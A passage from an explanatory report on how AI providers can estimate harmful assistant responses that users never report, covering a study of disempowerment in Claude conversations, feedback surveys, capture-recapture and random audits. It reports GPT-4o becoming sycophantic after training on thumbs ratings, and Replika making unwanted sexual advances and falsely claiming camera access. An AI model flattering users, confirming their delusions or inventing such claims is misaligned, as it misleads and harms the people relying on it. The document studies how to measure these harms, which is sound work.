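The most detailed public evidence on ratings and harm comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic published in January 2026 with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. They looked for disempowerment potential (see section 1) and divided it into three forms. Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant may give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user hands over moral judgements, such as whether their partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write in a break-up message.

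The researchers first measured how common these were in 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of human grades, though this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

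Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer at the severe level. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

The rate also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Feedback from a coding assistant, like the one at Google, is therefore a poor guide to this kind of harm.

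The thumbs-up rates in section 1 are the share of ratings that were positive. They come from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that people rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential had thumbs-up rates above the baseline for all three forms, and the pattern was consistent across subjects.

The rate was also above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs, and below it when they had acted in ways they often came to regret. These two results are partly circular, because the classifier relied on what users said about the outcome. It treated remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of an adopted belief, and remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" as signs of a regretted action. People who thank an assistant are more likely to give it a thumbs-up than people who say they regret following its advice. The results for disempowerment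 potential are less circular, because those grades depend more on what happened in the conversation than on how the user felt about the outcome.

In an AI-written summary of about 50 cases in which users had come to hold false beliefs, users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and lost money because of those beliefs. Most still held the belief, so from their point of view there was no harm to report, even though they had a feedback button.

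Even users who later regret what they did may not say so in the chat. Someone who damages a friendship by sending a message the assistant wrote may never reopen the conversation. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual harm, 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for regretted actions, are probably too low.

The study has several other limits:

- It covers only Claude, and other assistants have different users and behave differently.
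- Disempowerment potential is a risk of harm, and a provider's policy might allow many of these responses.
- The researchers judged ratings against whole conversations, so a user may have liked one useful answer in an otherwise harmful exchange.
- Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering response.

The thumbs-up rate also leaves out everyone who gave no rating, so it can't show how often harmed users give feedback. Anthropic could find out by comparing these conversations' share of rated conversations with their share of all conversations from the same weeks. If they made up 2% of rated conversations but 1% of all conversations, users would be twice as likely to rate them as to rate an average conversation.

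Changes in who gives feedback can also create misleading trends. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated interactions over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unclear. Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes as it improved, so fewer people left ratings about them. Disempowering conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common overall.

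### What the thumbs missed in the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update from section 1 shows that a model can become more sycophantic, or too eager to please, when a company also uses these ratings to train it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for users' mental health.

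As section 4 mentioned, thumbs ratings helped cause the sycophancy. During training, a model learns to produce responses that score well on one or more reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", as the company explained in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. But a thumbs-up doesn't show that nothing went wrong, because people may also like a response that harms them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

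*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's checks before release had mixed results. Automated evaluations did not catch the model's sycophancy. The company had asked human testers to focus on tone and style, without telling them to look for sycophancy, but some still said the model seemed slightly "off". In A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users, people liked the new version, and the company released it. Users then complained publicly that it was obsequious.

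A few testers and many members of the public noticed something that did not show up in the ratings, perhaps partly because ratings are usually averaged. Suppose an update raises the thumbs-up rate from 80% to 85% for 99% of users but harms the other 1%. Even if every harmed user gave a thumbs-down, the overall rate would rise to about 84%. If some of them enjoyed the flattery and gave a thumbs-up, it would rise further.

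The public complaints show that many people can recognise sycophancy, but the people it harmed may not have recognised it, since flattery is probably easiest to notice for those it fails to persuade.

### Complaints made elsewhere

Many complaints about AI assistants never go through the provider's own channels. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, about one in five respondents had shared feedback about ChatGPT elsewhere, most often on X, Facebook or Reddit. The question covered feedback of any kind, and the respondents were unusually engaged users, so the share of harmful responses that people post about could be much lower.

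Such complaints are convenient to find on Reddit because anyone can read them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 28,058 posts and 348,231 comments about seven chatbots from 51 Reddit communities. They kept only posts that named one of the chatbots, removed duplicates and comments of ten words or fewer, and used an AI model to identify the risks people described in the remaining 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. People most often raised concerns about whether the chatbot was accurate and reliable. Safety and fairness issues came up more in discussions of GPT models than in those of other chatbots, and privacy issues came up more in discussions of Gemini.

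These posts are useful for learning what kinds of problems people have, but they can't show how many harmful responses there are, because nobody knows what share of them lead to a post. The study also started from top-ranking posts, which favours stories that other readers found interesting. A funny or shocking failure may attract hundreds of comments, while an ordinary wrong answer about medicine attracts none. Differences between chatbots may also reflect who uses each community and what was in the news.

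App reviews can also make it hard to tell what happened. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users said it had made unwanted sexual advances, and others said it had claimed to be watching them through their cameras. One reviewer stated as fact that the company's workers in India had admitted to having access to users' cameras. The researchers think the chatbot probably invented such claims. A reviewer can therefore correctly report a harmful response while still believing the false claim that made it harmful.

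Other people sometimes report harm that the user doesn't. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 accounts, 90 of them about someone else. The survey included questions for these respondents about whether the affected person had withdrawn from real-world relationships or said that the chatbot was conscious. Friends and relatives might notice such changes before the user does, but a provider that accepts reports only from inside the user's chat would miss their reports. The accounts come from people who heard about the survey and chose to respond, so they don't show how common these harms are.

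Public incident databases collect the most serious cases, often from news coverage, but their entries don't always correspond to separate incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) discusses three records of harmful ChatGPT responses to vulnerable users. Two concern the same event, the death of a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. The third concerns a study in which CCDH researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. Adding up the records would count one death twice and treat a test as an incident involving a real user.

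Complaints to regulators are unlikely to show how many harmful responses go unreported. Making one generally takes more effort than posting on Reddit, and people have to know which regulator to contact. Regulators would therefore probably receive complaints about a small share of harmful responses, disproportionately those that cost people money or caused obvious distress. Estimating a total from these complaints would require knowing how likely each kind of harm was to lead to one, and that information is also missing for reports to the provider.

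## Ways to estimate the unreported total directly

The provider of an AI assistant has the conversations, the reports and often the output of its own safety software. It can use these to estimate how many harmful responses nobody reported, so it doesn't have to rely on a reporting rate from social media.

### Correcting for false reports

The formula in section 1 starts from valid reports, so it assumes that someone has reviewed them. A provider with only a raw count can try to subtract the mistaken reports statistically. If each response has one viewer, some reports come from harmful responses and the rest from harmless ones:

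reported share = prevalence × viewer reporting rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-report rate

Solving this for prevalence gives

prevalence = (reported share − false-report rate) ÷ (viewer reporting rate − false-report rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for correcting the results of screening tests.

In an invented example, an assistant gives a million responses, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Users report 50% of the harmful responses and 2% of the rest, producing 500 valid reports and 19,980 mistaken ones, or 20,480 in total. Doubling the raw count would give 40,960 harmful responses, about 41 times the true number. The correction recovers the true rate: (2.048% − 2%) ÷ (50% − 2%) = 0.1%.

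Unfortunately, it does so by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-report rate ruins the estimate:

| Assumed false-report rate | Estimated harmful responses (true number 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | About 5,100 |
| 1.9% | About 3,100 |
| 2.0% | 1,000 |
| 2.1% | About −1,100 |

An error in the viewer reporting rate matters much less here. If the provider assumed 40% instead of 50%, it would estimate about 1,300. Chance is a bigger problem, because even if the provider knew both rates exactly, random variation in the number of mistaken reports could easily put the estimate anywhere from about 400 to 1,600.

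Reviewing the reports first avoids most of this. Reviewers would find 500 valid reports, and dividing by 50% gives 1,000 without using the false-report rate. Reviewers make mistakes too, but if they wrongly confirmed 1% of the mistaken reports, the estimate would rise only to 1,400. They also don't need to read every report. A random 2,000 of the 20,480 would contain about 49 valid ones, enough to estimate the number of valid reports to within about 28%. Reviewing reports is also the obvious way to learn the false-report rate, so a provider that knows this rate precisely has probably already done the review that makes the correction unnecessary.

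AI researchers often have one AI model grade another's output, and they use the same correction because the grader makes mistakes in both directions, much as users do. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the grader's error rates on items with known answers and then applying the formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the grader barely separates the two classes. For reports, this would mean that users reported harmful and harmless responses at similar rates.

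*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. The model wrongly called 3.2% of dissimilar pairs similar. When it called less than 3.2% of all pairs similar, correcting for this error gave a negative estimate, which the researchers set to zero. A provider could do the same with reports, but that zero would mean the method can't detect the harm, and there could still be plenty of it. The researchers also had to assume that error rates measured on 164 pairs held for all 65,704. Users' false-report rate is probably less stable, since it could change if the provider moved the report button.

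### Estimating each type of harm separately

Section 4 argued that users report some kinds of harmful response far more often than others. If the provider knows the rate for each kind, it can sort the valid reports by type and divide each count by its own rate. Another invented example shows how this works and where it stops working:

| Type of harmful response | True number | Reporting rate | Valid reports |
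|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Bad advice the user didn't notice | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Harmful content the user asked for | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1,600 | 3.75% | 60 |

Doubling the 60 reports would give 120, but the true total is 1,600. Estimating by type recovers the 100 offensive responses (50 ÷ 50%) and the 1,000 pieces of bad advice (10 ÷ 1%), for a much closer total of 1,100.

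Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate can't recover the 500 harmful responses that users requested, because both are zero. The provider would receive no reports whether there were five such responses or 50,000. A tiny reporting rate would help only a little. At 0.1%, receiving no reports would be reasonably consistent with any number of such responses up to about 3,000.

The estimate for bad advice is also uncertain. With so few reports, chance alone could make the count 5 or 18 instead of 10, which would change the estimate to 500 or 1,800. If the true reporting rate were 2% instead of 1%, the estimate would be twice as high as it should be.

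Sorting by type still protects the provider from misreading a trend. If the provider fixes half of the offensive responses, reports fall from 60 to 35, a drop of 42%, but the number of harmful responses falls by only 3%.

A zero count has already occurred with a real AI system. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check decided whether each test conversation had failed. In one batch of 100 conversations, it recorded no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The researchers point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction fails here, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. In another batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems, which made a correction possible but very rough, since the 95% range for the detection rate ran from 6% to 55%.

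The check recorded only crashes and breaches of fixed rules. An AI judge also read the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but nobody had connected its notes to the check. An assistant's provider could similarly miss complaints that users make in the chat if it counts only the reports submitted through its form.

### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals such as fish. They mark and release one catch, then later make a second. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of the population.

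For harmful responses, one list could be valid user reports and the other could be responses that the provider's classifier flagged and reviewers confirmed. In an invented example, there are 60 confirmed reports, 400 confirmed detections and 20 responses on both lists. The classifier found 20 of the 60 reported responses, or one third. If it also found one third of all harmful responses, there are three times 400, or 1,200:

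total = reports × detections ÷ overlap = 60 × 400 ÷ 20 = 1,200

The two lists together contain 440 different responses, so about 760 are on neither. The estimated capture rate of user reports is 60 ÷ 1,200, or 5%, the same as the share of classifier detections that users also reported (20 of 400). By this logic, if Activision's one in five refers to incidents, users would also have reported one in five of the Call of Duty incidents that the software missed.

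The simple formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small, and no answer at all when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction deals with this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

total = (60 + 1) × (400 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1,164

An overlap of 20 still leaves a lot to chance. The usual 95% range around this estimate runs from about 780 to 1,550.

The method requires both lists to be free of false entries. If the provider used 2,500 unreviewed reports, of which only 60 were valid, the simple formula would give 50,000 instead of 1,200. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which examines links between parts of a computer-checked mathematical proof, gives the general rule for a simple case: if one list is complete and correct, false entries on the other multiply the estimate by one divided by that second list's precision.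 The provider also has to match the lists correctly. If it missed five of the 20 matches, perhaps because the classifier logged whole conversations while users reported single responses, the estimate would rise from 1,200 to 1,600.

A harder assumption to meet is that the lists are independent, meaning that a harmful response is no more likely to be on one list because it is on the other. Obvious cases tend to break this assumption, because both users and classifiers find them easily. The following invented figures produce exactly the same lists as before:

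| | Blatant | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 5,100 | 5,200 |
| Reported by users | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Detected by the classifier | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| On both lists | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The formula again gives 1,200, but the true total is 5,200. Within each column the lists are independent, so a provider that could tell blatant cases from subtle ones could estimate them separately and get the right total. In practice, though, an overlap of two is too small to rely on. Chapman's correction would lower the estimate for subtle cases from 5,100 to about 3,500.

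The estimate can also be too high. If users mostly report slurs and the classifier mostly finds scam emails, the two lists will overlap little. But at AI companies, the lists seem more likely to miss the same responses, especially if the company trained its classifier on past user reports. The estimate would also leave out any harmful response that neither users nor the classifier could ever find.

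A recent test on AI agents shows how much capture-recapture estimates depend on the choice of lists. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used the method to estimate how many actions were missing from agents' logs. The test replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that carried the log records, so some records were lost. A separate ledger kept the true count. On average, about 7% of the actions in a run were in no log.

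Theodoro compared two activity logs with a record of what had changed by the end of the run, such as altered data and sent messages. The 95% range for the number of actions contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. When the estimates used only the two activity logs, the range contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates averaged 54 actions too low in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so neither was much help in estimating what the other had missed.

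In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs 20% more likely to lose actions that the end-of-run record also missed. The 95% range then contained the true value only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so its width didn't reveal the error. A provider therefore has to look at how its lists are produced to judge whether they are independent. Harm reports and thumbs-down ratings would be a poor pair, because both depend on the same user noticing and objecting to the response.

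### Random audits

The most direct method is to have reviewers judge a random sample of conversations, ignoring user reports at first. The share they find harmful is an estimate of prevalence that doesn't depend on whether users noticed the harm, minded it or knew how to report it.

The drawback is the size of the sample. To measure a prevalence of p to within a relative margin e at 95% confidence, the provider needs about

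n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × e²)

conversations. For a rate of one in a thousand and a margin of 20%, that is 3.84 × 0.999 ÷ (0.001 × 0.04), or about 96,000. They would contain about 96 harmful conversations, and it is this small number that limits the precision. A rate of one in 100 would need only about 9,500 conversations, while one in 10,000 would need about 960,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

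With an audit like this, a provider could estimate how many harmful conversations go unreported. Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations in a month and the audit finds that 0.1% are harmful. That is 100,000 harmful conversations, give or take 20,000. If reviewers confirm that users reported 3,000 different harmful conversations that month, the capture rate is about 3%, and about 97,000 went unreported. The provider could then use that rate to estimate totals from later reports on the same product, until the interface, the users or the model changed. It would have to count conversations rather than responses throughout, since one conversation can contain several harmful responses.

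**Two-stage sampling** reduces the amount of reviewing. A classifier first sorts the conversations into likely and unlikely cases, and reviewers then check a large share of the likely ones and a small share of the rest. With invented figures for 10 million conversations:

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 50,000 | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 7,000 |
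| Not flagged | 9,950,000 | 20,000 | 6 (0.03%) | About 3,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 21,000 | 146 | About 10,000 |

These 21,000 reviews give a margin of about 26%. A simple random sample would need about 56,000 to do as well.

Reviewers would find only six harmful conversations among the 20,000 unflagged ones they read, but those six represent about 3,000 harmful conversations. If the provider skipped the unflagged conversations, it would put the total at 7,000 and leave these out. The six are also the main source of uncertainty, because one more or one fewer changes the total by about 500. Even if the reviewers had found none, the provider couldn't rule out that the classifier had missed as many as 1,500 harmful conversations.

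Pinterest has used a version of this method every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples posts, favouring those with many views and high risk scores. It then weights each sampled post to correct for this, so the risk scores affect the precision of the estimate without biasing it. Using the scores raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the samples six- to elevenfold. The company measures the share of views that go to such posts, so a post with more views counts for more.

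An AI model labels the sampled posts, which cuts the cost of labelling by about 95% compared with human review but brings back the problem of false positives. If 0.1% of views go to rule-breaking posts and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of its violation labels will be wrong. Missed violations matter much less, because missing 10% of them lowers the estimate by only 10%. Pinterest therefore has people check a random subsample of the labels, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the errors are large enough to matter.

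Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. This is evidence that reports can be a poor guide to trends even after someone has checked them. Dobi and colleagues give some likely reasons, including that some users don't report content they were looking for. They keep the prevalence figures confidential, so nobody outside the company can calculate Pinterest's capture rate.

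*Who's in Charge?*, which covers 1.5 million Claude conversations, is the closest thing to such an audit for an AI assistant. Its screening model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations for a larger model to grade. If it missed severe cases at the same rate as the rest, the share with severe reality distortion potential would be about 0.084% instead of 0.076%. The screener also excluded users with malicious intent, so the study can't be used to count the harmful content they requested.

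Privacy limits what an audit can do. Pinterest can label posts without knowing who saw them, but an assistant's conversations may contain a user's medical history or an account of their marriage. In the Claude study, the researchers viewed no user data without permission. This protects users, but it makes the classifier's errors on ordinary conversations harder to check, because a person has to read the text to find them.

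Auditors may be unable to read some conversations because of a user's settings or a business customer's contract. If these conversations have a different rate of harm from the rest, the audit's estimate will be wrong even with a huge sample. For example, if auditors can't read 20% of conversations and harm is twice as common in those, an audit of the rest would find a rate of 0.1% when the overall rate is 0.12%.

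Reviewers also see only the transcript, so they may not know that an accusation against a neighbour is false. They may need a pharmacist to spot a wrong dose. An audit counts only the harm its reviewers can recognise, so it can miss some of the subtle errors that users miss.

A provider could test the model instead of reading conversations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes an efficient way to estimate the probability that a model produces a harmful output. To turn these probabilities into a total, the provider would still need to know how often users send each kind of request.

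### Measuring the reporting rate itself

A provider can measure how often users report harmful responses instead of counting the responses themselves. One way is to plant items that researchers already know are harmful or harmless and see which ones people report. The mock comment feed was a test of this kind, and it measured both the viewer reporting rate and the false-report rate.

Its results also show why a provider would have to run its own test. Suppose users reported 2% of a million responses. Correcting for false reports with the rates for abuse and criticism from Study 1 (47.1% and 1.3%) gives about 15,000 harmful responses. Using the rates from Study 4b (58.5% and 3.5%) gives a negative number, even though the two experiments used the same button and nearly the same instructions.

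Planted tests are much harder to justify in a real assistant. Enock and colleagues obtained consent from their participants and told them afterwards that the comments weren't real. A provider can't secretly have its assistant tell someone the wrong dose of a medicine to see whether they report it. If the provider explains the test and asks for consent, people will watch for bad responses and will probably report more of them.

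As a compromise, the provider could recruit adult volunteers who agree that a few of their responses over the next month may contain planted faults. It could keep the faults mild, such as a rude remark or an obvious factual error, and correct each one soon afterwards. To measure a reporting rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, it would need around 1,800 planted responses, ideally each shown to a different volunteer. But the test would provide little information about dangerous medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, where the reporting rate matters most and planting faults would be least acceptable.

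In a prompted survey, the provider picks users at random the day after a conversation and asks whether the assistant said anything harmful. If a user says yes, the provider asks permission to review the conversation, then checks its records to see whether the user had already reported it. This method doesn't require anyone to create harm and, unlike Ofcom's survey questions, doesn't rely on people remembering whether they made a report.

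Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 users answer and reviewers confirm 100 harmful responses, six of which the users had reported before the survey. The reporting rate is 6%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 12%. This rate covers only harm that users noticed. If they missed another 100 harmful responses, the capture rate would be 3%. People who ignore the survey may also be less likely to report, which would make the measured rate too high.

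### What happened in drug safety and crime statistics

Two other fields have been comparing reports with more complete counts for decades, using methods much like these.

Doctors and other health professionals can report suspected adverse drug reactions, meaning harmful and unintended effects of a medicine, to national or local systems. To measure how many go unreported, researchers monitor a group of patients intensively and, much as in an audit, check which of the reactions they find are also in the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, which implies a total about 17 times the number reported.

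No single multiplier would have worked across these studies. In the middle half of them, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so the multiplier ranged from about six to 50. In five studies of general practice, the median unreported share was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for the more serious ones.

Later figures vary even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Only 4% had reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. These harms are similar and hard to overlook, so the difference probably has more to do with the people and institutions doing the reporting. *Factors Associated with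 Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

Professionals' own accounts suggest much less under-reporting. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 62% of 132 surveyed health professionals said they had always reported the suspected reactions they became aware of. But 55 had never reported one, and 43 of those said they would have if they had recognised one. Someone who never recognises a reaction can truthfully say they report every reaction they recognise. The same would be true of a user who never notices an assistant's mistakes.

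Crime statistics rely on a survey of victims. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, explain that US police records cover crimes reported to law enforcement, while the National Crime Victimization Survey interviews households about crimes whether or not anyone reported them. The survey also asks whether the police found out. According to Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, the police learned of 48% of violent crimes in 2024. Doubling the reported number would therefore have given roughly the right total for violent crime as a whole, though it would have failed for most of the individual crimes:

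| Type of crime, United States, 2024 | Reported to police | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 47.9% | 2.1 |
| Rape or sexual assault | 23.6% | 4.2 |
| Robbery | 73.4% | 1.4 |
| Aggravated assault | 69.1% | 1.4 |
| Simple assault | 40.4% | 2.5 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 75.0% | 1.3 |
| Other theft | 25.4% | 3.9 |

Victims reported aggravated assault more often than simple assault, which is consistent with people reporting more serious harm more often. Rape and sexual assault are a clear exception. Victims in the survey may stay silent for many reasons, including fear of reprisal and the belief that the police couldn't or wouldn't help, and these reasons may be strongest for some of the worst crimes.

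The rates also changed over time. Between 2023 and 2024, the reported share fell from 46% to 24% for rape and sexual assault and rose from 42% to 73% for robbery. Applying the 2023 rate to the rapes and sexual assaults that reached the police in 2024 would have given about 288,000, roughly half the survey's estimate of 561,000. Some of this change may be noise, because the 2024 figures come from only half of the usual sample. The overall rate for violent crime moved only from 45% to 48%, so the average can stay steady while the rates for individual crimes change a lot.

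Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that about 49% of the people selected for the survey took part in 2024, down from close to 90% in 1993, and that the published margins of error don't account for bias from those who declined.

The wording of the questions also affects the estimate. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, gave half of the 2024 sample a redesigned questionnaire. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 8.2 million violent crimes in 2024 using the new version, while the old one had given 6.7 million. The new figure for rape and sexual assault was 62% higher. The bureau warns against comparing results from the two versions, and a provider that changed its definition of harm or its instructions to reviewers between audits would have to be equally careful. It could run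 both versions side by side for a period, as the bureau did, so that a change in the method isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant.
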